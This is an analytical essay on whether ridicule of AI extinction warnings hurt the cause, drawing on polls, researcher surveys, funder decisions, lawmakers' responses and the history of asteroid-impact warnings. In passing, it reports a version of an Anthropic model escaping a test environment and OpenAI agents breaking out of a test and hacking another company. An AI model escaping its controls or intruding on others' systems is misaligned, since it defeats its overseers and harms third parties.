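Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt in November 2022. He had been effective altruism's most famous donor, and his foundation had given large sums to work on AI risk. Newspapers that had rarely mentioned the movement asked whether its ideas had encouraged his fraud.

Most Americans had no opinion of effective altruism before the collapse. In April 2022 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in the movement, surveyed 6,130 American adults and estimated that 6.7% had heard of effective altruism by a loose standard, and 2.6% by a stricter one that required some sign that they knew what it was. Its surveys after the collapse also found that only a small minority could say what effective altruism was.

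Members of the movement reacted more strongly. Rethink Priorities surveyed them in December 2022 and found that their satisfaction with the community had fallen by half a point to one point on a ten-point scale. More than 30% said they had substantially lost trust in its leaders or public figures. Even so, their feelings about the movement as a whole averaged about 7.5 out of 10.

The scandal therefore did its clearest damage among the people who knew the movement best. Publicity alone can't explain that damage, because there had been a real fraud and some members lost grants or jobs when the money disappeared. Mockery, such as a joke about Bible study, gives members much less reason to change their minds than the fraud did.

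The collapse also came only months before presidents and prime ministers began discussing the risk of extinction from AI. The disgrace of a leading funder did not prevent those discussions, but it is impossible to know whether officials would have listened sooner without the scandal.

### Laughter at the White House

TIME published Yudkowsky's call for a worldwide moratorium on 29 March 2023. The next day Peter Doocy, a Fox News reporter, quoted Yudkowsky's prediction that "literally everyone on Earth will die" at the White House press briefing, and asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether she agreed that this did not sound good. Other reporters laughed. Jean-Pierre joked about Doocy's delivery, then pointed to the administration's existing work on AI.

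Official attention still grew quickly. In early May Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of four AI companies. Later that month Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met three company heads, and the statement issued afterwards listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. In June Sunak announced the AI Safety Summit, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration in November warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

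Yudkowsky's article was at most a partial cause of this. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its most capable model, two weeks before the article, and the Future of Life Institute had published its open letter one week before. At the beginning of May Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most respected scientists in the field, left Google to speak freely about the danger, and at the end of the month hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement on extinction. Any of these would have been easier for an official to cite than Yudkowsky. The governments also adopted milder policies than he had proposed. They chose voluntary commitments, reporting rules and safety institutes, and none adopted a moratorium.

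Public awareness of the danger also rose between the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys of December 2022 and April 2023, but ChatGPT's first months were in the same period. In a Rethink Priorities poll that April, 51% of Americans polled supported a pause in AI research and 25% opposed it. Few of them are likely to have got the idea from Yudkowsky, who had called for something far more drastic than the six-month pause in the news.

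The episode is better evidence against a strong version of the claim that dismissive publicity does harm. If ridicule of one spokesman were enough to make officials avoid a subject, they should have avoided discussing extinction after 30 March. Instead, they could take up the warning from people they respected, an option few officials had in 2010.

### Reviews and sales of the 2025 book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* looks like a natural test of the theory that bad reviews help little-known authors. Stephen Marche, reviewing it in The New York Times, compared it to a Scientology manual. Adam Becker's review in The Atlantic ran under a headline about the "useful idiots" of AI doomsaying. The Guardian's reviewer was much more favourable. The book reached the Times bestseller list soon after it came out in September 2025.

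That success is weak evidence about the reviews' effect, because MIRI had been asking supporters to order copies since May. Publishers and bookshops usually count advance orders in a book's first week of sales, so many of those early buyers had decided to buy before critics could influence them. Endorsements from well-known people and its authors' many interviews may also have raised the book's sales. Berger and colleagues could compare each novel's sales with an earlier trend, but a book reviewed in its first weeks has almost no earlier trend to use.

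The book's political effect is just as hard to isolate. In October 2025, a month after the book came out, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, which is close to MIRI's position. It drew wide support, with signatories ranging from Hinton to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. But the institute, not MIRI, had gathered that support, and several of the scientists who signed had been giving similar warnings for years. No government has adopted the worldwide halt advocated in the book.

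### Protests, hunger strikes and violence

In September 2025 the activist Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Two men held shorter strikes outside Google DeepMind's London office. Reporters often treated the strikers as curiosities, and neither company changed its plans.

PauseAI is a small movement that has grown, according to its own figures. In 2025 it announced that it had more than 600 members, chapters in 13 countries and new funding from the Future of Life Institute. Its roadmap lists over 2,000 people on its Discord chat server, more than 100 volunteers and over 40 media appearances. Joining a chat server takes much less commitment than volunteering, so the number of volunteers is a better guide to what the campaign can do. None of these figures is tied to a particular article, and a grant from a sympathetic foundation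 is poor evidence of what newspaper readers thought.

The announcement also describes a victory in Washington. PauseAI's volunteers and others had contacted senators about a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The campaign can't have been decisive, given that margin and the opposition from many state officials and child-safety groups.

A quieter campaign in Britain had a more specific result. In August 2025 PauseAI UK published an open letter in which more than 60 politicians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. TIME had reported that the company did not let the government's AI Security Institute test Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months after the letter, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The company may have planned this anyway. But the campaign had made a precise complaint that journalists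 and politicians could check, and the coverage was more about Google's conduct than the protesters'.

Supporters of confrontational tactics argue that publicly condemning people who work at AI companies brings in recruits and donations. PauseAI US, the American counterpart of PauseAI, has leaned towards that approach, and in late 2024 it had only enough money to last until the end of the year. One year's accounts aren't enough evidence to judge the claim, particularly as the shortfall came after a large funder turned the group down. PauseAI has since formally withdrawn its endorsement of PauseAI US.

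Violence threatened these groups' reputations more seriously. Early in 2025 reporters linked the Zizians, a group that had broken with the Rationalists years before, to several killings, including that of a border patrol agent in Vermont. That November OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an apparent threat from a man previously associated with Stop AI, a group that had blockaded the company's doors. In April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house, and the man police arrested had been on PauseAI's Discord server. PauseAI condemned the attack.

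*The activist's dilemma* implies that stories like these should have hurt the groups more than any Terminator picture, because readers were judging conduct that nearly everybody thinks immoral. The attendance figures don't show that harm. PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 people at its London march on 28 February, which it called the largest protest so far focused on AI. About 1,000 came to its rally in November. But people who attend a rally are the least likely to have been put off, and by then something much larger than a few bad headlines had happened, which could also have affected turnout.

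### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a post on X on 8 September 2026. He wrote that those building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the end of the decade. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the post had more than 115 million views by the following day.

He was hardly the first insider to say this. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares his post with earlier ones:

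| Who warned | When | Views of the post |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, leaving OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, leaving Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, leaving Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 100 million within days |

Hinton was much better known than Coxon, and in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for slowing AI development. So neither the content of this warning nor the standing of the person who gave it explains why it spread so widely.

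In this case, by contrast, colleagues who still worked at Anthropic backed him up. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, another research leader there, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried. The computer scientist Cal Newport found these replies more shocking than the resignation. His headline accused Anthropic of threatening to kill billions of people. The headline is very hostile, but a reader who accepts it will think AI is more dangerous.

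Lichtenberg's main explanation is timing. When Hinton left Google, data centres were not a political issue. By early 2026, polls showed that public opinion had turned against them. By September, Reuters/Ipsos found that 64% of respondents did not think building them rapidly was a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. People who already resented the industry may have been more willing to believe it was endangering them.

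He also discusses what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he was right. The idea resembles the 2023 argument that repetition would win respect for the cause. Three years of stories about extinction, some of them mocking, may have helped prepare readers for Coxon's post. But nearly the same coverage had preceded Sharma in February, and he reached about a hundredth of the audience, which suggests that something else mattered more.

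Events that year had also given people new reasons to worry about AI and made warnings about losing control of it sound less like fiction. TNW's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that Anthropic dropped one of its safety commitments in February, a version of its Mythos model escaped from a controlled test environment in April, and the White House forced two of the company's models offline in June. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked into another company.

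### The dismissive replies

Critics on the left and the right suspected a campaign. The journalist Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, called such warnings "a tried-and-true way to build market hype". On the right, the editorial board of Issues & Insights argued that such a sudden panic "can't be organic", in a piece that Welborn (2026) shared as *Who’s Orchestrating The AI-Hysteria Campaign?*. The board's evidence was that people had been giving the same warning for years. That is a fair reason to ask why it spread this time, but Lichtenberg shows that its spread can be explained without supposing that anyone organised it.

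Coxon answered the charge of hype by telling Axios that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares were due to vest, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. Tenbarge reported that Coxon had been there for only about six weeks, or a few months at most. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that, by his own account, he had spent a total of three years in research at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both statements can be true, but a reader who saw only Tenbarge's would think him much less qualified.

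A commentary in Fortune (2026) made the better objection that Coxon had accused the companies of recklessness without offering documents, dates or examples, and had proposed no law or other remedy. It quotes the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting". The tone is mocking, with a line borrowed from *The Real Housewives of Salt Lake City*, but Coxon could have answered the complaint by supplying evidence. Axios took the warnings seriously but also said they were impossible to check.

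A week after the resignation, while the story was at its height, a minority of Americans thought AI leaders' warnings of extinction were a sales pitch. Public First, a London polling company, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about half thought that AI leaders who gave such warnings genuinely believed them, while 26% thought they were trying to make their products look powerful or important. The poll was too early to measure the effect of Serazio's and Ball's articles, which appeared in October.

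Trust in the companies doesn't explain why people accepted the warnings. In a poll later that month, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Apparently many people can distrust an executive and still believe that he fears his own product. This is one of the few pieces of evidence from the public, rather than from an experiment, that people can have a bad opinion of the messenger and still accept the message.

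### What the polls asked

The poll figures that circulated that autumn came from questions that differed more than the headlines did. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Quinnipiac University Poll asked about concern. Politico asked about the size of the risk, and CBS News, in *Will AI harm humans?*, asked about models acting on their own. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) presented an earlier poll of 3,008 registered voters on whether extinction was likely.

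| Poll | Date in 2026 | What people judged | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico | 13–15 September | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% "almost certain", 20% "significant", 26% "moderate"; 22% very small or none |
| CBS News | Published 18 September | Whether AI models "will act on their own to harm people" | Most worried that they will |
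| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | Concern that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 14% not so, 11% not at all concerned |

Quinnipiac and The Argument asked different questions, so their results of 73% and 27% don't show that fear nearly tripled over the summer. Someone who thinks there is a 2% chance of extinction could reasonably be "somewhat concerned" that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival, yet would not call extinction likely. CBS's question covers any kind of harm to people, which might include harm from one faulty car. Landymore (2026) headlined an article on the Politico poll *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, although a quarter of respondents had chosen "moderate" and the pollsters had not asked about terror.

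In the summer of 2023, a poll for the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, had already found that 76% of American voters believed AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". That is slightly more than Quinnipiac found three years later, after Coxon, the book and the protests. Again the wording differs, since it is easier to agree that something could happen eventually than to be concerned about it. Whether concern seems to have surged or declined slightly since 2023 therefore depends on which poll from that year is compared with Quinnipiac's.

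Comparisons are safer when a pollster has repeated a question. Quinnipiac asked whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that 55% expected more harm in March, and Quinnipiac found 53% in September. The March figure was up 11 points from a year earlier. Reuters and Ipsos also asked repeatedly whether AI was having a negative effect on society. *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that 39% thought so in a poll that ended on 20 September, up from 36% in August. Although 69% had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown, the three-point rise is within the margin of error for polls of this size (1,277 respondents in September and about as many in August).

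Opinion had been turning against AI well before Coxon resigned. A Gallup survey with Bentley University, reported by Semafor, found that nearly four in ten Americans believed AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. *Rutgers' Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge (2026)* found that 30% felt angry about AI in August, up from 19% in late 2024. These questions are about harm in general, so they could miss a jump in fear of extinction. But the results make it unlikely that one month of coverage transformed public opinion of AI.

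The best trend on extinction itself comes from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*:

| Concerned about AI causing the end of humanity | 2023 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42% | 61% | +19 points |
| Conservatives | 45% | 44% | −1 point |

In 2023 conservatives were, if anything, slightly more worried than liberals. Since then Trump has dismissed warnings about extinction and championed the industry, which may have limited concern among his supporters and raised it among his opponents. In a September poll reported in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. The gap was smaller in Politico's poll, where 70% of 2024 Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk. Battiston and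 colleagues wrote in March that AI had not become strongly polarising, but American liberals and conservatives had clearly begun to move apart on extinction.

### Why the organisations can't claim the increase

None of these polls asked people where their opinions came from. Over the same three years, AI went from writing passable essays to doing much of the work of professional programmers, and people encountered it at work and in their children's schools. A liberal who became worried between 2023 and 2026 may never have heard of MIRI. The division between liberals and conservatives also fits national politics better than the organisations' publicity, which was not aimed at one side.

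The warnings that reached most people in September came from employees and heads of AI companies. Even a post on the forum page of PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, attributed the sudden interest to Coxon's resignation. It urged readers to "do nothing but contact journalists and policymakers" for the next few days, and said the Overton window, the range of positions politicians can safely take, was about as open as it was ever likely to get.

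The organisations may still have had an indirect influence that polls don't measure. Hubinger worked at MIRI before he joined Anthropic, and Metz described how Rationalist ideas had shaped several of the industry's leaders. If MIRI persuaded the people who later persuaded the public, its contribution was large, but it would have come through years of essays, conversations and jobs. The mockery in Harper's or Slate would have had little to do with it.

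### From concern to support

Support for slowing AI down was broad in September. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought slower development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this delayed them. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that in October about eight in ten wanted the government to give high importance to keeping AI under human control.

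Fewer people wanted the pause that PauseAI calls for. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what American companies should do, 30% chose to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, and 47% chose to slow down. CBS News also summarised its results as a wish to slow development but not stop it. Politico found more support for stopping, with 48% agreeing that AI was "good enough" and that development should pause, and 31% wanting it to continue. But Politico offered only those two positions, so people who preferred a slowdown had to choose one of them or give no opinion.

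Rethink Priorities found 51% support for a pause in April 2023, and Politico found 48% three years later, which gives no sign that support grew. The questions differed too much to show that it stayed level. Still, campaigners who expected concern about extinction to turn into support for a pause would have hoped for a clearer increase, at least among liberals.

People may also hold these opinions without acting on them. In The Argument's June poll, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely left AI off their list. They may not have meant "likely" very seriously, or they may have thought voting couldn't help. Coxon's resignation could have changed this, but the September polls measured concern and policy preferences, not which issues would decide people's votes.

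Politicians responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quoted Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, who wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were mandatory safeguards and testing. Trump still opposed slowing down because of competition with China. Ortutay and Sanders found that few Americans thought either party was better at handling AI.

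There is less evidence about the groups themselves, because none of these polls included questions about MIRI or PauseAI. Attendance at PauseAI's London protests roughly tripled between February and November, which is substantial growth for a small organisation, but it was still very small compared with the audience for Coxon's post. The November protest also followed two months of warnings from the industry's own leaders, which may have contributed to the increase.

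## Whether researchers, funders and officials react differently from the public

National polls include too few AI researchers, grant-makers or legislators to show what they think. The user multifoliaterose worried about these audiences in 2010, and they were the reason a reader of the Harper's article wanted MIRI to stay out of the headlines in 2015. The break-even example also depends heavily on how many researchers an article puts off.

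### What AI researchers believe

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, around the time of CSER's launch. They had noticed that some people worried about superintelligence while others ignored it or took it for science fiction. On average, respondents gave an 18% chance that human-level AI would lead to an existential catastrophe. The average was 24% among people who had attended conferences on human-level AI and 8% among 29 of the field's most cited authors.

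Katja Grace and colleagues have since surveyed much larger samples of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5%, but respondents disagreed widely. Kestin and Soares cite a 2023 question about AI causing extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, on which 1,321 researchers gave a median of 5% but a mean of 16.2%. Those figures imply that the more worried half averaged at least 27%. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of the 2023 respondents, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome that bad.

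The researchers' mean estimate falls between the averages that ordinary American and Dutch readers gave the Existential Risk Observatory before and after seeing a news item. The questions differed, and most of the researchers Grace contacted didn't reply, but the figures don't suggest that specialists find the danger far less believable than other people do. The effect of mockery on researchers' opinions can't be isolated from these figures, because the same people were also watching AI improve and hearing warnings from famous colleagues.

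*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey emailed to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Of the 111 who replied, about two-thirds were academics and about ten worked on AI safety. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

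Many respondents didn't know the safety vocabulary. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or knew only the name, and 63% knew as little about "instrumental convergence", the expectation that a machine with almost any goal will also try to preserve itself. The least familiar of the four safety terms was "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's name for what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, which 77% had never heard of or knew only by name.

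People who knew the terms tended to be more concerned. Among those who knew at least a fair amount about supervising AI systems more capable than humans, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. But the first group had only about 25 people, so 15% is about four people. Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were also less likely to call the risks overstated (a correlation of −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers). The ten or so safety researchers could account for much of this correlation, since they knew the terms best and rejected the claim most firmly.

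Field suggests that scepticism may owe more to unfamiliarity than to disagreement, and that this may be partly because public discussion often presents cartoonish versions of the danger, such as the Terminator. The survey can't test this, because a researcher who has never come across the arguments would answer much like one who knows MIRI's reputation and has avoided its writings for years. Another might have read a summary, found it weak and seen no reason to learn the terms. It is also possible that researchers become worried first and then read the arguments.

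Field also asked each respondent to read one of four passages. They most liked the one by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, but no passage clearly changed their opinions. Only 87 people got that far, about 22 per passage, so the study could have missed any effect that wasn't very large. Still, the result is consistent with the Harvard event, where newcomers raised their estimates and self-described experts didn't. If specialists' opinions are firmer than the public's, a single mocking profile should also change them less.

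One respondent's comment shows how hard it is to separate contempt from disagreement. Apparently responding to a passage in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted rapid progress from recent trends, the respondent said it smelled of the futurist Ray Kurzweil's thinking. That looks like reputation spillover, but the respondent also objected that a chip with as many transistors as a brain has neurons wouldn't necessarily think like a brain. Researchers could separate contempt from disagreement by giving specialists the same argument under Hinton's name, under Yudkowsky's and under none. They could also ask whether the specialists would attend a workshop on it.

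### Why a funder limited its grants

Funders have been more open about their reasons. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, is one of the largest funders of work on AI risk and gives mainly through Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025). In June 2024 Good Ventures decided to stop funding several small areas that together made up less than 5% of its yearly grants. It also declined to start funding research on whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration.

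Explaining the decision in public comments, Moskovitz wrote that research on digital minds encouraged people to think that worries about AI depended on machines becoming conscious, as in "Terminator scenarios", and that this caused problems for the wider movement as well as for him. But he thought "PR risk" was too narrow a description, because controversial grants also used up energy, attention and political influence, which were scarcer than money. His example was a 2019 grant to a group that later supported a controversial district attorney in San Francisco. People there still held it against him, although he hadn't voted for the district attorney, and a public explanation had helped only a little.

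Habryka, who had called most journalists "traps", runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, and has depended on such grants. In the podcast episode *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, he argues that Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. After that, according to Habryka, a project had to be both good and obviously low in reputational risk, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts warn that the episode is one-sided.

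Reputation clearly affected which organisations got money, but mockery of the fear of extinction doesn't seem to have been the main reason. Moskovitz complained that he had discovered he had paid for a platform for somebody he loathed, and that outsiders took him for a follower of Bankman-Fried. One commenter pointed out that most of the bad press had been about FTX and AI risk, yet Good Ventures was still willing to fund work on AI risk and was leaving areas that had attracted little bad press. Moskovitz thought AI safety deserved more of his attention. He had become warier of particular groups and projects but still believed in the danger. In 2010, multifoliaterose had urged donors to make the same distinction.

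Caution about reputation may also deter other donors. Habryka argued that the willingness to fund strange ideas had helped attract Tallinn and the cryptocurrency entrepreneurs Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb. Moskovitz questioned whether his grants had brought in their money, and Habryka had no figures to settle the question. Good Ventures later became open to funding research on digital minds again.

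### What lawmakers have been willing to say

ControlAI's briefings are the best record of how politicians respond to the warning when somebody explains it to them. Andrea's *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* counts more than 200 parliamentarians briefed in little more than a year, starting in December 2024, and two House of Lords debates that followed from ControlAI's work. It also lists the witnesses at a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. Fifteen years of jokes about MIRI had not prevented its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, from being one of them.

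The support of 110 or more British lawmakers for ControlAI's campaign is stronger evidence than the number of briefings. Opponents can mock a public endorsement, so it tests whether embarrassment deters politicians better than a private opinion does. But 110 is at most about 8% of the members of the two houses at Westminster, and ControlAI can't tell whether politicians who ignore its emails find the subject ridiculous or are just busy.

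American politicians have also discussed the subject after people laughed at it. In December 2023, eight months after reporters laughed at Doocy's question in the White House briefing room, the Senate held a forum called "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Omaar (2023), an analyst at a technology policy think tank, began her written statement for the forum with a section on "Fears about god-like AI". In April 2026, five months before Coxon resigned, Democrats and Republicans on a House subcommittee shared their worries about AI at a roundtable. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) describes the discussion as turning existential, although several of the worries it lists are narrower, such as federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots.

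These examples can't show how many politicians stayed silent for fear of looking foolish, because people rarely say so. In the asteroid case, though, a scientist who took part recorded what happened when officials faced ridicule.

### Asteroids and the "giggle factor"

In the late twentieth century, researchers who warned that an asteroid could destroy civilisation called the usual reaction the "giggle factor". Don Yeomans, who headed NASA's programme on near-Earth objects, recalls in The Dish's *From Amnesia To Armageddon* (2013) that people would laugh and ask when an asteroid had last hit. According to Newsweek (2014), people dismissed the NASA scientist David Morrison as a crank.

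In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez and their colleagues argued, from a layer of iridium in Italian rock, that an asteroid about six miles wide had killed the dinosaurs. The warning about asteroids grew out of this evidence, and Chapman (1998) gives an insider's account of what followed in *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard*. NASA held a workshop on the present danger in 1981, and its members drafted a 90-page report that was never published. Some people suspected that this was because NASA was nervous about proposals to fire nuclear weapons at asteroids. Chapman interviewed those involved and concluded that the chairman, Eugene Shoemaker, had taken on too much work and never finished the report, so official silence may have causes other than embarrassment.

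Other scientists did avoid the subject. In 1988 the organisers of a conference on mass extinctions rejected a paper by Chapman and Morrison about the present-day danger of asteroid impacts, partly because they feared it would distort a rational discussion of the past. After an appeal, the two were allowed a poster but not a talk. The organisers knew a lot about asteroid impacts, so they seem to have acted more from aversion than ignorance.

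Officials responded to later events as follows, mostly by Chapman's account:

| Event | What officials did next |
|---|---|
| 1989: an asteroid passes fairly close to Earth | In 1990 a House committee directs NASA to study how to find and deflect asteroids |
| 1992: Morrison's Spaceguard Survey proposes six telescopes for $50 million, plus $10 million a year | In 1993 NASA allocates less than $500,000 to searches |
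| July 1994: a comet hits Jupiter | Congress requests a search plan, but in August 1995 NASA advises against starting it |
| March 1998: astronomers wrongly announce a possible impact in 2028 | The House holds a hearing in May, and NASA opens an office for near-Earth objects in July |
| February 2013: a meteor explodes over Chelyabinsk in Russia | Congress questions NASA's administrator in March |

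Journalists laughed at the researchers and also suspected their motives. The second study that Congress had requested led to a 1992 workshop at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, where weapons scientists such as Edward Teller discussed ways of stopping an asteroid. The organisers kept the press out. The Wall Street Journal ran the headline "Never mind the peace dividend, the killer asteroids are coming!" Critics thought that weapons scientists wanted new work now that the Cold War was over, and that astronomers wanted telescopes. Serazio makes a very similar argument about AI companies in 2026. Mellor (2007) argues in *Colliding Worlds* that the astronomers' own stories drew them towards the weapons scientists, because a story in which technology saves the world from an asteroid seems to require a weapon.

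Ridicule affected officials too. After Vice President Dan Quayle expressed concern about asteroids in a speech, columnists mocked him, and he was reportedly angry with the aide who had arranged it. Chapman believes the giggle factor and the controversy over Teller's plans were at least part of the reason NASA wanted little to do with the subject. NASA printed few copies of the two studies and issued no press releases about them. But the official in charge also thought asteroid searches would compete with the basic research he favoured, so NASA might have been reluctant even without the ridicule.

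The comet that hit Jupiter in 1994 left black spots as large as Earth, which amateurs could see through small telescopes. Chapman believes it made the public see an impact on Earth as a real possibility rather than a theoretical curiosity. The Christian Science Monitor's *If Asteroids Drop In, Will We See Them Coming?* also dates the change to 1994. Congress asked for a new search plan before the last fragments had struck. The plan would have cost about $60 million over ten years, but NASA cited its budget and Congress let the matter drop.

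In March 1998 astronomers announced that a mile-wide asteroid might hit Earth in 2028, and withdrew the warning a day later. This damaged confidence in their calculations, but it also revived Congress's interest in asteroids. NASA's *U.S. Congressional Hearings and Statements* (2008) lists a hearing on 21 May 1998 about finding 90% of near-Earth objects wider than a kilometre within a decade. Members of both parties criticised NASA for neglecting the subject, and NASA promised to roughly double its spending on searches. *Deep Impact* had just opened and *Armageddon* was about to. The films probably helped, but they came so soon after the false alarm that nobody can separate their effects from those of the alarm.

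Researchers were still complaining about ridicule in the early 2000s, which suggests that neither evidence nor publicity had removed it. In 2000, the Los Angeles Times' *Sometimes the Sky Does Fall* reported that American astronomers still had trouble with the "giggle factor", and that NASA was spending only $2 million a year and had fallen years behind schedule. An OECD official interviewed in Lyman (2003), *'Giggle factor' is no laughing matter to scientists*, called it the biggest barrier. In 2005 Congress nevertheless told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020, but NASA missed the deadline.

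Officials acted on asteroid risk long before people stopped joking about it. NASA's yearly spending on near-Earth objects rose from about $4 million in 2009 to $40 million in 2014. The increase had begun before the Chelyabinsk meteor, which injured more than 1,000 people and which, according to Knight Science Journalism, a front-page New York Times story treated as vindication for a private group that had been watching for asteroids. In 2019, Slashdot's *Expect a Major Asteroid Strike in Your Lifetime, Says NASA Head* reported that NASA's administrator was still acknowledging the giggle factor and insisting that the subject was "not about Hollywood". In 2022, NASA successfully pushed an asteroid off course in a test. Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* quotes Ord's judgement that no other existential risk is "as well-handled".

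The researchers may also have overestimated how badly the press treated them. Mellor (2010), in *Negotiating uncertainty*, found that asteroid scientists worried about media coverage undermining their authority, but journalists typically accepted their account of the danger. This pattern resembles the hostile media effect.

Asteroid researchers had evidence that people who warn about AI lack. They could count craters and calculate that an object more than a kilometre wide hits Earth about once every 100,000 years, or a 1 in 1,000 chance per century. There are no past AI catastrophes of that size to count, and researchers' estimates of the chance of one range from almost zero to the 99% given by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. People also saw the kind of impact astronomers feared happen on Jupiter, at a safe distance. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in 2026, which showed that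 AI systems can escape their developers' controls, but not that one could cause human extinction.

Asteroid researchers also asked for much less than people who want a worldwide halt to AI development. A search for asteroids cost a few million dollars a year, and the people with most to lose were other astronomers competing for the same grants. A halt would cost some of the world's largest companies a great deal. Astronomers who have tracked an asteroid for long enough can also calculate whether it will hit, whereas nobody has an equally reliable way to establish that a future AI is safe. A politician could support a telescope despite some ridicule from colleagues, but supporting a halt is a bigger risk, so the same amount of ridicule may deter more people.

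The people giving the warning also differed. Luis Alvarez had won a Nobel Prize, and Shoemaker had done much of the work proving that impacts had made craters on Earth. They and their colleagues were the leading specialists in their subject, whereas SIAI in 2010 was an outside group trying to convince specialists. The AI case became more similar in 2023, when Hinton and other leading AI researchers took up the warning.
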